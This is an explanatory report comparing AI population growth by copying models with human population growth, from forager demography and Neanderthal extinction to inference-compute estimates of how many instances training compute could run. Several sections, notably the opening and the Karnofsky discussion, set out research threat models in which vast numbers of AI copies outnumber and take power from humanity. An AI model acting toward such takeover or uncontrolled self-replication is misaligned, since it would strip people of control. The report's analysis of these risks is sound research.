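# AI population growth by copying compared with human population growth

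## What is being compared?

A human population grows by births, and each child needs about two decades of care and schooling before doing an adult's work. An AI population grows when someone loads a trained model onto more computer chips, and each new copy can immediately do whatever the model can do. Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI compare the two because an AI no smarter than a capable person might still have enormous effects, or even take power from humanity, if enough copies were running.

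The comparison draws on an older argument about apes. Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, gave a well-known short version in a 2015 TED talk, subtitled on Amara as *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* He compared Kanzi, a bonobo who had mastered 200 word-symbols, with the physicist Ed Witten. He argued that their brains are basically the same, though one is a little larger and perhaps wired differently in places. Only 250,000 generations have passed since their last common ancestor, and complicated mechanisms take a long time to evolve, so the differences cannot be very complicated. Yet those differences took one lineage "from broken-off tree branches to intercontinental ballistic missiles". According to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, he sometimes makes a similar point about gorillas, noting that they and people are both primates, but one species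 dominates the planet while the other is close to annihilation. If a modest difference in minds produced that difference in power, machines with still better minds could do the same to people.

The ape comparison depends on whether the difference between humans and apes is really "modest". A human brain has about three times the mass of a chimpanzee's, and the human line also acquired language and a habit of teaching its young. Even so, humans did not become powerful quickly. Fifteen thousand years ago, people with much the same brains as ours were still hunting and gathering. Since then, the changes have mostly been in the number of people and the knowledge they passed on to one another. On this reading, the ape comparison is already partly about population, and it gives less support to the idea that one clever machine would be enough.

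Magnus Vinding also objects to the analogy, because chimpanzees can hardly understand human politics or science, while people can say quite a lot about minds far greater than their own. His example in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020) is a Matrioshka brain, a hypothetical computer built around a whole star. Mathematics and physics limit how much it could compute and how fast it could exchange messages with another such brain, and game theory suggests that patterns inside it would compete for its finite resources. This is a fair reply to the claim that advanced AI must be incomprehensible, but a weaker reply to worries about its power, since people can understand a rival's limits and still lose to it.

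The argument from copying does not require AI to be smarter than people. Zershaaneh Qureshi gives a current version in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, a February 2026 article for the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours. Qureshi repeats the ape comparison (AI might do work as far beyond people as calculus is beyond chimpanzees), then adds that AI systems, unlike people, are easy to copy at scale, given enough hardware. For an AI able to replace a human engineer, Qureshi puts the feasible number of simultaneous copies anywhere between thousands and hundreds of millions.

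Three claims make up the argument, and a reader could accept one and still reject the next:

- A new copy arrives already trained. It needs no childhood, though it may still have to learn the particulars of a job.
- Compute, meaning computing capacity, sets the number of copies at work. If so, chips and electricity take the place that births and upbringing have in human populations. Money and law might bind sooner.
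- Greater numbers give power. This one is about politics and conflict more than computing, and the other two could be true without it.

### The terms

The AI systems are mostly language models, programs that answer questions, write software or operate other programs by continuing text. A trained model consists of weights, a long list of numbers that training has adjusted until the model performs well, so copying the weights copies everything the model learned.

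A copy is one set of a model's weights, stored or loaded on chips, and an instance is one running stream of work. When one person asks a chatbot for a recipe while another has it check a contract, two instances are running, and both may use the same loaded copy. Writers often use the two words interchangeably. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects that the resources used to train a powerful model could later run "millions of instances" of it, then calls them copies. The difference matters for counting because a stored copy does no work, while every instance takes up time on a chip. In this report, "AI population" therefore means the number of instances running at one time, except where an estimate counts human-equivalent workers.

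Running a trained model is called inference. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, compares the cost of training to what Microsoft spent to develop Windows, and the cost of inference to what one person spends to run it at home. Training happens once and costs a great deal. Inference costs little per use, but its total cost rises with the number of users.

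Engineers measure compute in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as multiplying two decimal numbers, and in FLOP/s, operations per second. Training a model takes a certain number of FLOP, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP/s. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, performs about 10^15 FLOP/s at the 16-bit precision common in AI work. Because companies own many kinds of chip, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, counting a chip with four times the computing power of an H100 as four. The unit doesn't account for memory, which also limits how many instances a chip can serve.

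Language models process text in pieces called tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word, so a 300-word email is about 400 tokens. Counting tokens makes it possible to compare a model's output with a person's.

A human-equivalent worker is the amount of running AI that does as much work per day as one person working eight hours, on tasks the AI can do. Suppose a translator gets through 2,400 words in a day, and an AI instance translates the same pages equally well in twenty minutes. Running without a break, the instance does 72 days' worth of the translator's work every 24 hours, so it counts as 72 human-equivalent workers. That figure applies only to translation. If the translator also visits clients and the AI cannot, the instance counts as zero workers for that part of the job. An estimate of "a hundred million AI workers" can therefore be right for one occupation but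 badly wrong for the economy as a whole.

### Growth and doubling time

A population grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same growth factor, g, every year. One per cent growth means g = 1.01, and a population that quadruples each year has g = 4. After t years, a population that starts at N reaches N × g^t.

The doubling time T is the number of years after which g^T = 2. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives T × ln g = ln 2, and so

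T = ln 2 / ln g

where ln 2 is about 0.693. The table applies the formula to a few growth factors, and adds the time each would need to turn one individual into a million, which takes about twenty doublings.

| Yearly growth factor g | Doubling time | Time to grow a millionfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 69.7 years | 1,388 years |
| 1.02 | 35 years | 698 years |
| 2 | 1 year | 20 years |
| 4 | 6 months | 10 years |
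| 10 | 3.6 months | 6 years |

Small changes in g matter a great deal near the top of the table, where moving from one to two per cent halves the doubling time. Further down, the practical question is usually how long the rate can last, because ten years of quadrupling requires building and powering enough hardware for the final population.

The formula assumes that g stays constant. Economists call growth superexponential when the growth rate rises, and such a population has no single doubling time. If the first doubling takes four years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the times add up to eight years, and mathematically the population becomes infinite at the end of the eighth year. No physical population can do that, so such a curve can describe at most a limited period, before some shortage slows growth.

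### Where the idea came from

The argument from copying is older than language models. In *If Uploads Come First*, an essay for the magazine *Extropy*, Robin Hanson (1994) imagined that engineers would learn to model a particular human brain in software, unit by unit, before they learned to write human-level AI from scratch. He called the result an upload. Engineers could copy an upload's state to a second machine while the original kept running, and the copy would start work at once, with no upbringing or vocational training. The number of uploads could then grow as fast as factories could make new hardware, if somebody paid for it and nobody prevented it.

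Hanson's example is a contract lawyer who agrees to be copied if the copy could earn enough to find its life worth living, perhaps after repaying a loan for its own hardware. Even if only a few lawyers reasoned this way, they would keep copying themselves until wages in the trade fell close to the lowest any of them would accept. Many practicing lawyers would then be copies of one person. The essay argued that economics and politics, rather than biology, would limit reproduction. Hanson also saw obstacles to copying, since a large family of near-identical minds might do badly in trades that value creativity, and newcomers need time to learn jobs from the people already doing them. He assumed that one brain would need 10^15 instructions per second, which is about the arithmetic speed of one H100, although an instruction and a FLOP are not quite the same and nobody knows whether his figure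 is right.

Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) builds on Hanson's economics and asks how copies of one mind would treat each other. It adds the possibility of groups whose members would accept deletion for shared aims. It also notes that an employer could save a worker's state at its freshest, run that state on a short task, delete it, and load the saved state again for the next task. Shulman cites Hanson's growth models, in which an economy of such workers doubles every few weeks or less. Doubling every three weeks would multiply output about 170,000 times in a year, and mines, power stations and chip factories would have to grow at roughly the same pace. The figure is better read as a result of the models than as a forecast.

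In January 2010, Shulman (2010) had applied the copying argument to intelligent software in general in an Oxford seminar, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, so it no longer depended on anyone learning to scan a brain. Hanson replied at length in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He took the paper as a supporting argument for the view that a single powerful mind would soon rule the world.

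Moral philosophy was the next field to take up copying. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) asks what people would owe to machines with conscious experiences and interests of their own, and reproduction is one of several reasons it gives why such machines might have very large claims on the world's resources. It states the demographic contrast more sharply than earlier work, saying that changes that would take human populations several centuries could happen within a fraction of one lifetime. Hardware production could expand for as long as the output of the new minds paid for it. An operator could also delete an old digital mind and immediately replace it with a full-grown mind of the newest edition, whereas people take nine months to produce what the paper calls "a drooling baby". An AI population could therefore renew its skills whenever a better model came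 out, rather than over a generation. The full argument assumes digital minds that can do the work and that matter morally, but the demographic part requires only that they can do the work.

Karnofsky brought the idea into the debate about AI risk. *The Duplicator*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, argued that the ability to copy human minds could cause an explosion in productivity, and his later Cold Takes post on defeat argued that AIs with only human-level abilities could outnumber and overpower humanity. The phrase "population explosion" became attached to the argument in *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*, an 80,000 Hours interview (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), when the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, used it and Karnofsky replied, "That's exactly right."

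In that conversation, Karnofsky explained why AI population growth might accelerate. For most of history, he says, more people had more ideas, the ideas produced more resources, and the resources fed more people, a loop that tends to produce superexponential growth. A couple of centuries ago the link from resources to people broke, because people who grew richer stopped having more children. AI could restore the link, since money can buy chips and chips can run more AIs. Those AIs might also find ways to run on less compute, and doubling their efficiency would let the same hardware run twice as many. He grants that experiments and construction in the physical world would slow some of this down, and most of the disagreement is about how much.

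He also thinks there is reason for concern even if AI never becomes smarter than the most capable people, because there could be so many AIs. Wiblin regretted that hardly anyone had made this argument, and partly blamed himself. Hanson's essay from 29 years earlier has a section headed "A Population Explosion?"

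## How fast did human numbers grow?

People multiply only as fast as women can bear children and raise them to adulthood. *A Theory of Human Life History Evolution* (Kaplan, Hill and colleagues, 2000) compares wild chimpanzees with four hunter-gatherer peoples, using data from periods when those peoples ate almost entirely wild food and had no real access to modern medicine. The women had their first child at 19.7 years on average. When a child survived, the next was born about three and a half years later. Sixty per cent of children lived to 15. Chimpanzees first give birth more than five years earlier than women, but they wait about five and a half years between births, and only 35 per cent of their young reach 15.

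Food from other people makes the shorter human birth interval possible. A young chimpanzee feeds itself after weaning, at about five. A human child stops nursing at about two and a half but depends on adults for far longer. In every forager society with data, children produced less food than they ate until their mid- to late teens. By 15 they had eaten more than a quarter of the food they could expect to eat in their lives but had acquired less than a twentieth of the food they would ever acquire. Adults make up the difference, so a mother can have several dependent children at once if somebody has food to spare.

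These quantities combine into a growth rate. Let b be the number of children a woman bears, s the share of them who survive to adulthood, and G the average age of mothers when they give birth, here about 28 years. Since about half of all children are girls, each woman leaves R = b × s / 2 adult daughters, and the yearly growth rate is roughly

r = ln R / G

*The Global Decline in Human Fertility* gives an average of 4.7 children per woman for present-day hunter-gatherers. If 60 per cent of children survive to adulthood, R, the number of surviving daughters per woman, is 1.41. The population then grows by 1.2 per cent a year and doubles in 57 years. If only half survive, growth drops to 0.6 per cent. With four children per woman and half surviving, R is 1 and the population stays constant. Later childbearing also slows growth by lengthening the generation time, G. Having the same number of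 children ten years later would reduce growth from 1.2 to 0.9 per cent. The formula assumes that every girl who reaches adulthood lives through all her childbearing years, so it overestimates growth.

### Booms and crashes

Anthropologists have usually measured growth rates of 1 to 3 per cent a year among living foragers. These rates cannot be typical of the past because, as *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?* (Tallavaara and Jørgensen, 2020) points out, they would turn 100 people into billions in less than 2,000 years. Archaeologists estimate prehistoric growth by counting radiocarbon-dated remains from each period, and they find far slower growth, about 0.04 per cent a year both in Australia over the last 5,000 years and in Wyoming and Colorado between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago. Researchers call this mismatch the forager population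 paradox.

Tallavaara and Jørgensen argue that both figures are right because they measure different things. Their evidence includes tax records of the Sámi in northern Norway and Finland, who lived mainly by hunting and gathering in the sixteenth and early seventeenth centuries. In good periods the Sámi population grew by 1 to 3 per cent a year, and then it crashed. War between Russia and Sweden caused one collapse in the southernmost communities. Another, between 1645 and 1655, followed rapid growth, and officials and the Sámi blamed scarce game and hunger. The researchers simulated the radiocarbon record that such booms and crashes would leave, and the simulated dates showed only the smoothed average. On this account, 0.04 per cent reflects how slowly the number of people the land could feed was rising, and gives little indication of how many children people had.

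Disasters alone probably could not have held growth down that far. *Stochastic models support rapid peopling of Late Pleistocene Sahul*, a simulation of how people settled Ice Age Australia and New Guinea, gives each area a 14 per cent chance per generation of a catastrophe that kills about half the people there. That is about one halving every 200 years, enough to cancel growth of about 0.35 per cent a year. Foragers who grew at 1 per cent a year between disasters must also have run short of food or land.

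### From foragers to the present

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) assembles estimates of world population over a million years. Every row of the table except the last comes from that paper. Each growth rate is the average up to the next date in Kremer's series, and the doubling times are calculated from the rates. The 2026 figures are United Nations projections, as given in StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026).

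| Date | People | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 BC, foragers | 3.3 million | 0.003% | 22,000 years |
| 10,000 BC, farming about to begin | 4 million | 0.0045% | 15,000 years |
| 4000 BC, early farmers | 7 million | 0.07% | 1,000 years |
| AD 1 | 170 million | 0.06% | 1,240 years |
| 1800 | 900 million | 0.58% | 120 years |
| 1960, near the peak rate | 3.0 billion | 2.0% | 34 years |
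| 2026 | 8.3 billion | 0.83% | 84 years |

The table's first rows are the least reliable. Kremer's figures for dates before 10,000 BC come from a single source published in 1960. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) calls those figures speculations and replaces them with estimates from genetic evidence. It models total world output rather than headcount, but income per person hardly changed for most of history, so output and population grew together. In its model, output doubled every 224,000 years while people hunted and every 909 years once they farmed. The 909-year figure fits the table's figures for early farmers well.

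Kremer's explanation for the acceleration is the loop from people to ideas to resources that Karnofsky later applied to AI, and his paper gives it a mathematical form. Everyone can use an invention once it exists, so the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of possible inventors. If population always rises to the limit that technology allows, its own growth rate is proportional to its size:

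growth rate = k × population

If the growth rate rose in proportion to population, the table's rate of 0.58 per cent at 900 million people would imply about 1.9 per cent at three billion, close to the actual 2.0 per cent of the 1960s. At 8.3 billion, it would imply about 5.3 per cent, more than six times the true rate.

Taken literally, the equation also makes the population infinite at a definite date. Early attempts to fit such curves to population put that date in the early twenty-first century, and Hanson recalls that they became a standard warning against taking a model too literally. The version that best fit his own output data reached infinity in 2004.

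Kremer knew that the simple rule had stopped working, and a more general version of his model allows growth to fall as people become richer. The growth rate peaked at over 2 per cent in 1963 and was under 1 per cent by 2020 (Ortiz-Ospina, 2026, *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*). The United Nations (2024) expects the population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and fall to 10.2 billion by the end of the century.

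### The fastest that people have managed

The Hutterites, an Anabaptist community who live in shared farming colonies in Canada and the northern United States, came close to the maximum rate of human population growth. They opposed birth control and strictly avoided it until the second half of the twentieth century. According to *Modelling the age pattern of fertility*, married women born up to the early 1900s had around ten children each, a figure that is unusually reliable because the colonies kept careful family records. They also had enough land and food and, unlike foragers, modern medicine.

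In 1874, 443 Hutterites set up communal life in what is now South Dakota. By 1990 there were about 31,500, an average growth rate of 3.7 per cent a year. Growth was faster in the earlier decades, so 4 per cent is a fair round figure for the fastest growth that people have sustained. The rate could hardly have been much higher, because the Hutterites had about 46 births per thousand people in 1950. Without newcomers, that would give growth of only 4.6 per cent a year even if nobody died.

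The rate did not last. Births had fallen to about 38 per thousand by 1971, and Anabaptist World's *Census documents growth of Hutterite population, colonies* reports 544 colonies in 2024, up from 483 in 2009. That is growth of 0.8 per cent a year in the number of colonies, not the number of people.

A population of 1,000 would take about 34,500 years to grow to a billion at the archaeological rate of 0.04 per cent a year. It would take about 700 years at 2 per cent a year, and about 350 years at 4 per cent, the Hutterites' highest rate.

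The faster a human population grows, the larger its share of children, who eat more than they produce. A population that grows at 4 per cent a year doubles in a little under 18 years, so if nobody joins from outside, at least half of the people alive at any moment were born in the last 18 years.

### Small advantages and the Neanderthals

When two populations compete for the same land, a small difference in their growth rates can decide which of them survives. The archaeologist Ezra Zubrow made this point in 1989 with a model of Neanderthals and modern humans living side by side. He concluded that a mortality disadvantage of around two per cent could have driven the Neanderthals extinct in about 30 generations, or roughly a thousand years.

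If one population grows faster than another by d per year, the ratio between them is multiplied by e^(d × t) after t years. Suppose a region can feed 20,000 people and starts with 10,000 Neanderthals and 10,000 modern humans. If modern humans grow faster by 1 per cent a year, they outnumber Neanderthals by 22,000 to one after a thousand years, which leaves less than one Neanderthal. If the difference is a tenth of a per cent, this takes ten thousand years, which is still quick for prehistory.

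A two per cent penalty that applied only once per generation would cut the Neanderthals' relative numbers by less than half over 30 generations. To produce the extinction in a thousand years that Zubrow found, the extra deaths have to recur throughout life, or competition has to make the losing side's position steadily worse. The land must also be full, because two populations with room to expand can both grow for a long time, at different speeds.

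Later models make the Neanderthals' extinction look even easier to explain without a large modern human advantage. Popular Archaeology's *Declining fertility rates may explain Neanderthal extinction, suggests new model* describes simulations in which Neanderthals died out within 4,000 years after an 8 per cent fall in fertility. The researchers presented these as possible scenarios and did not claim to know what happened. A team led by Krist Vaesen gave its simulated Neanderthals the same abilities as modern humans. Wageningen University's *Neanderthals possibly responsible for their own extinction* explains that their small numbers still put them at considerable risk from inbreeding, difficulty in finding mates, and runs of bad luck in births and deaths. Science Focus' *Neanderthals may have died out without help from modern humans* adds that the problems of a shrinking population could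 by themselves explain the loss of any group of under 1,000. Vaesen's team thought the extinction probably had a mixture of causes. If a slight disadvantage, or none at all, is enough for extinction, the extinction is weak evidence of how large the disadvantage was.

In 2011, the Cambridge archaeologists Paul Mellars and Jennifer French compared Neanderthal and early modern human numbers in the Périgord in south-western France, which has Europe's densest concentration of sites from the two groups. According to the University of Cambridge, they found that modern humans entered the region in at least ten times the numbers of the Neanderthals already there. They inferred this from increases in the number of occupied sites, the amount of stone tools and animal remains within each site, and the size of the areas occupied.

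All three measures are indirect. A group can leave more tools behind without being larger, because it makes more of them or stays longer in one place. The estimate also multiplies the three ratios together, so their errors multiply. If each ratio were 50% too high, a true threefold difference would look tenfold.

Other archaeologists quickly objected. João Zilhão told the Associated Press that the methods were outdated and that modern humans had assimilated the Neanderthals rather than replaced them, though Christopher Ramsey of Oxford thought the paper quantified what many already believed. Dogandžić and McPherron (2013) published a formal comment on the tenfold claim, *Demography and the demise of Neandertals*, in the *Journal of Human Evolution*. An earlier study, *Evidence for declines in human population densities during the early Upper Paleolithic* (2008), had used animal remains to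 argue that population densities in western Europe fell early in the Upper Paleolithic. Modern humans may well have been more numerous, but the tenfold figure is one contested estimate from one region.

Genetic evidence has since partly supported Zilhão's point about assimilation. Most people whose ancestors come from outside Africa carry around two per cent Neanderthal DNA, so the population that outgrew the Neanderthals also absorbed some of them.

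### Did advantages spread by birth or by learning?

In the compounding argument, an advantage spreads because people pass it to their children, who then multiply. But people can also pass an advantage to their neighbours. Farming is the best-studied case. It may have spread because farmers' children moved on and cleared new land, which their descendants came to fill, or because local hunter-gatherers stayed where they were and took up farming after watching the farmers.

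Archaeologists describe the first process with a wave-of-advance model. If farmers multiply at a rate a, and people scatter at random around their birthplaces by an amount D, measured in square kilometres per year, the farming frontier moves at

v = 2√(a × D)

With growth of 2.5 per cent a year and D at 10, v is one kilometre a year, roughly the average speed at which farming crossed Europe. Births and short moves could therefore account for the whole expansion. But teaching neighbours to farm also moves the frontier forward, so the match does not prove that they did. A population of 1,000 farmers growing at 2 per cent a year would reach 2,000 after 35 years, or 4,000 if each household had also taught one other household to farm by then.

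Researchers therefore try to measure how fast the farmers were multiplying. If farming spread faster than births and migration allow, that would suggest hunter-gatherers were learning to farm. Earlier studies used a growth rate from pre-industrial farmers who had settled empty land elsewhere. *Estimating the relative importance of demic and cultural diffusion*, a study of Scandinavia ("demic" means by the movement of people), instead estimates the rate from local radiocarbon dates, leaving out hunter-gatherer sites to count only farmers.

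Skeletons also provide evidence of this transition, because a growing population has more children relative to adults, and so more of its dead are young. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* finds that the proportion of young skeletons rose after farming arrived, which suggests about 720 years of growth followed by nearly 1,000 years of relative stability. Farming allowed the land to feed more people, and the population apparently reached the new limit after a few centuries. *A Bayesian approach for fitting and comparing demographic growth models* dates a marked change in population growth in Kyushu, in southern Japan, to about 100 years after the first evidence of rice farming. The delay could mean that a small group of immigrants took time to multiply, or that local people adopted rice slowly.

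Ancient DNA is better evidence than dates for whether farming spread through migration and births or through contact between peoples. Early farmers across much of Europe had mostly Anatolian ancestry, from what is now Turkey, and only a little from the hunter-gatherers who had lived there before them, so farming spread there mainly through migration and births. Around the Baltic, local hunter-gatherer ancestry lasted much longer. In the Near East, where farming began, the early farmers of Anatolia, the Levant and Iran were genetically distinct, so the practice, or parts of it, must have passed between them by contact.

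Learning matters still more in recent history. Japan industrialised within a few decades without large-scale immigration from industrial countries. Kremer gives the example of Belgium, which he thinks is rich because its people have the skills and institutions to use technology invented elsewhere, not because Belgians invented much of it. Since technology can cross borders much faster than populations can grow, his claim that larger populations progress faster applies to the whole group of people who can learn from one another. He found support for this claim by comparing societies that had no contact with each other. Those that started with more people later had faster growth in technology and population.

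The premise that human advantage spread by reproduction is about right for the first farmers in much of Europe, but it describes the spread of industry poorly.

### Chimpanzees and the first four million

Conservationists estimate that there are very roughly 170,000 to 300,000 wild chimpanzees, so there are now roughly 28,000 to 49,000 people for each one. The genetic estimates that Hanson used suggest that there were about 10,000 human ancestors two million years ago, and about half a million sometime between a million and 500,000 BC. For most of the human past, then, there were about as many people as there are wild chimpanzees now, or fewer.

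The chimpanzee figure is low partly because the human population grew. Kaplan and colleagues collected birth and death rates that imply wild chimpanzees are slowly declining. They suggest that habitat destruction may be one reason, though deaths from viral epidemics may also have made the natural death rate look too high. There were probably many more chimpanzees before people cleared so much forest, perhaps a million as late as 1900.

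By about 10,000 BC people lived on every continent except Antarctica, but Kremer gives a figure of only four million for the world population at that date. That is fewer people than live in Norway today, or about one for every 30 square kilometres of ice-free land. The long-run growth rate until then had been barely above zero. Kaplan and colleagues attribute the spread to people's ability to work out new ways of hunting and gathering, so that they could live on the plants and animals of almost any place. Large numbers came later, mostly with farming and industry, and people became able to clear the forests where chimpanzees live only after that.

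## What does it take to run another copy of an AI?

Adding an adult to a human population takes about two decades, while starting another instance of an existing AI model takes between a fraction of a second and a few hours if chips are free to run it.

A company does most of the work once, when it trains the model, copies the weights, and loads them into the memory of the chips that will run it. Each loaded copy can run many instances. An instance begins when somebody sends the model a task and ends when the model finishes its answer. If a loaded copy has spare capacity, starting another instance requires no copying.

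### Moving the weights

Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a trillion weights. At four bits each, they take up 500 gigabytes, half of a one-terabyte laptop drive. The slower part of starting another copy is loading the weights into the fast memory of the right chips.

The best timings come from reinforcement learning, a type of training in which a model attempts tasks and a program scores the results. Some chips adjust the weights while others run the model on the tasks, so those running it need new weights after each adjustment. *fabric-lib* (Licker, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that sent the weights of Kimi K2, an earlier trillion-weight model, from 256 training chips to 128 running chips in about 1.3 seconds. Earlier systems took between 10 and 100 seconds for models of similar size, partly because they collected all the weights on one chip before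 sending them out. In the new system, every training chip sends its share directly.

Other teams report longer times. LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026) describes cutting the transfer for Kimi K2 from 53 seconds to 7.2. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) reports that sending 260 gigabytes for a smaller model takes about 0.7 seconds per machine, but the chips can't start work again for 15 to 18 seconds because the system also has to gather, convert and load the weights. With less careful engineering, the delay is much longer. A speaker at a conference, in a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), said a full update for a model of Kimi's size takes minutes to hours, depending on the setup.

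All these chips already had power, a fast network and the right software, and someone had to buy them.

### How one copy serves many instances

*Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, examines what limits the number of instances by modelling Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips that work as one machine. The model's weights fill less than 4 per cent of the rack's 13.4 terabytes of fast memory. Reading the weights out of that memory is a bigger problem than storing them.

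The model handles a request in two stages. It first reads the whole input at once and stores some numbers for each token, called the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to process the input again. Then it writes the answer one token at a time. For every new token, the chips fetch the weights and that request's cache from memory. The rack can move 576 terabytes per second, so fetching 500 gigabytes takes about 0.87 milliseconds. An answer of 1,000 tokens needs 1,000 fetches, which take about 0.87 seconds.

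Requests that run together share each fetch of the weights, so this takes as long for one request as for a hundred. Suppose B requests run together, each with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. In Epoch's idealised version, the times are roughly

memory time = 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds

arithmetic time = 1.5 × B milliseconds

where 0.5 × B is the time for fetching each request's own cache. The chips can fetch and calculate at the same time, so the longer of the two times decides how long the whole batch takes. The two are equal at about 870 requests. The table applies the formulas to a few batch sizes.

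| Requests running together | Time for the batch | Tokens per second, whole rack | Tokens per second, each request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 s | 1,150 | 1,150 |
| 100 | 0.92 s | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 870 | 1.3 s | 667,000 | 767 |
| 2,000 | 3 s | 667,000 | 333 |

As the number of simultaneous requests grows from 1 to 870, the rack's output rises 580-fold while each request slows by only a third. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chips can fetch data, limits output in this range, and each extra request adds little to the data they must fetch. Beyond 870, the chips' arithmetic capacity is fully used, so another request only slows the others.

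Longer inputs lower that limit. As the model reads, it compares each token with the ones before it, so the arithmetic for this step grows with the square of the input length. At 25,000 tokens, about the average for AI agents that write software (programs in which a model works through a task in many steps), output stops rising at about 130 requests. The cache also grows, by about 35 kilobytes per token. An instance with 128,000 tokens of input has about 4.5 gigabytes of cache, which the chips must fetch again for each token it writes. The cache for 110 such instances is as large as the weights they need. Epoch's final estimates imply that the same chips write about a fortieth as many tokens with inputs of this length as with 8,000-token inputs.

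Real machines run slower than the idealised model predicts. Epoch compared its model with 111 test runs and estimated that chips reach about 65 per cent of their rated arithmetic speed and 30 per cent of their rated memory speed, and lose another 5 milliseconds on each token. These corrections cut the estimate for one rack from 640,000 tokens per second to 400,000. The test runs used substantially less hardware than a full rack, so the corrected figure is still an extrapolation.

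The 5 milliseconds alone would limit a single request to 200 tokens per second, well below the 1,150 in the table. Measurements of Kimi K3, a newer model with 2.8 trillion weights, show a similar pattern. LMSYS (2026) reports that a request running alone got about 113 tokens per second, or 423 when a small model guessed the next few tokens for the large one to check. A setup built to serve many requests reached 2,808 tokens per second per chip.

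The number of instances a rack can run therefore depends on how fast each one writes. Epoch takes 35 tokens per second as the slowest speed users will accept. At that speed, a rack producing 400,000 tokens per second on short inputs could run about 11,400 instances from one loaded copy of the model. At 100 tokens per second each, it could run 4,000.

### How many instances could the training compute run?

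Training a large model takes so much compute that the same amount could run a great many instances of it. Let C be the compute used in training, in FLOP, and let r be the rate at which one running AI uses compute, in FLOP/s. Over t seconds, one AI uses r × t. Dividing C by this gives the number of AIs that the training compute could run for that long:

N = C / (r × t)

In his Cold Takes post on how AIs could defeat humanity, Karnofsky assumed that a human-level AI would take 10^30 FLOP to train and 10^14 FLOP/s to run. The compute used for training could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 317 million years, which is enough to run some 300 million copies for a year each. Karnofsky compared this number of AIs with a world working-age population of about five billion, and noted that it was more than a hundred times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves.

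The choice of a year for t is arbitrary. If training took three months, the same chips could do that much computing again in the next three months, enough to run about 1.3 billion AIs at once.

Karnofsky took his inputs from older guesses in Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimated the compute needed for human-level AI, partly by comparison with the brain. He assumed that AI would arrive around 2036. His figure for the compute needed to run a copy was a tenth of the report's central estimate, and his training compute was about ten times its central estimate of what would be available by then. Changing only the running compute to the central estimate would reduce his answer to 32 million copies. Using central estimates throughout would raise his answer, he notes, because training would then use more compute too. 32 million H100s running at full speed would take a year to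 perform 10^30 FLOP.

Karnofsky's figure for r, 10^14 FLOP/s, looks less strange when compared with Epoch's rack. Dividing the rack's rated speed of 7.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s at four-bit precision among 11,400 instances gives about 6 × 10^13 FLOP/s each, a little below his figure. But that calculation is for short inputs, and with 128,000-token inputs each instance would need about forty times as much compute. Kimi K2.6 also can't do everything a person can do at a computer, and nobody knows how much compute a model that could do so would use.

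*Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* derives the ratio from the way companies train language models, without any comparison with brains. Suppose a model has p weights, and running it for one token takes k × p FLOP. Training takes about three times as much compute per token, since the system must also work out how to adjust the weights. A well-known rule of thumb, the Chinchilla scaling law, says that a model should train on about 20 tokens per weight, which is 20 × p tokens. So

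C = 3 × k × p × 20 × p = 60 × k × p²

Dividing the training compute by the compute needed to produce one token, k × p, gives 60 × p, so the training compute could produce 60 tokens for every weight in the model. Doubling the model's size quadruples the training compute but only doubles the compute needed to run each copy, so the training compute could run twice as many copies.

The post applies this to a model trained for a year on a quarter of the GPUs and similar chips that existed in 2023, when it was written. The same chips could then produce about 23 million tokens per second, enough for roughly 500,000 instances at 50 tokens per second each. Karnofsky's estimate was more than 600 times as large because he assumed about thirty times as much training compute and about a twentieth as much compute to run each instance. Both estimates use the same method, so anyone quoting such a number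 ought to give C and r with it.

### Longer reasoning means fewer instances

Since late 2024, AI companies have improved their models partly by having them write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's o1 was the first widely known example. These reasoning models use more compute per task, which raises r or, if the speed stays the same, the time each task takes.

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that if a company reaches some level of ability by spending 100 times more compute on each task, the new model can do only 1 per cent as many tasks at once as a model that reached the same level through more training. The company could instead run the same number of instances, each 100 times slower. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* also predicts fewer simultaneous copies if performance depends on more inference.

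In Ord's round numbers, a model at the level of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, has a trillion weights, trains on 10^13 tokens of text and uses 1,000 tokens per answer. Ignoring constants such as the factor of three above, the compute used to train it is enough for 10^13 / 10^3, or 10 billion, answers. If each answer takes 100,000 tokens of working, the same compute is enough for 100 million.

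Scaling up inference instead of training reverses the conclusion about expensive models. Ten times more training compute usually means about three times more weights, so C / r rises about threefold, whereas ten times more compute per answer cuts C / r tenfold. By Ord's rule of thumb, each order of magnitude of extra inference improves a model about as much as 0.7 orders of magnitude of extra training. Matching the benefit of ten times more training therefore takes about 27 times more inference. A company that chose inference would end up with about 85 times fewer instances than one that chose training, though the two models would be equally capable.

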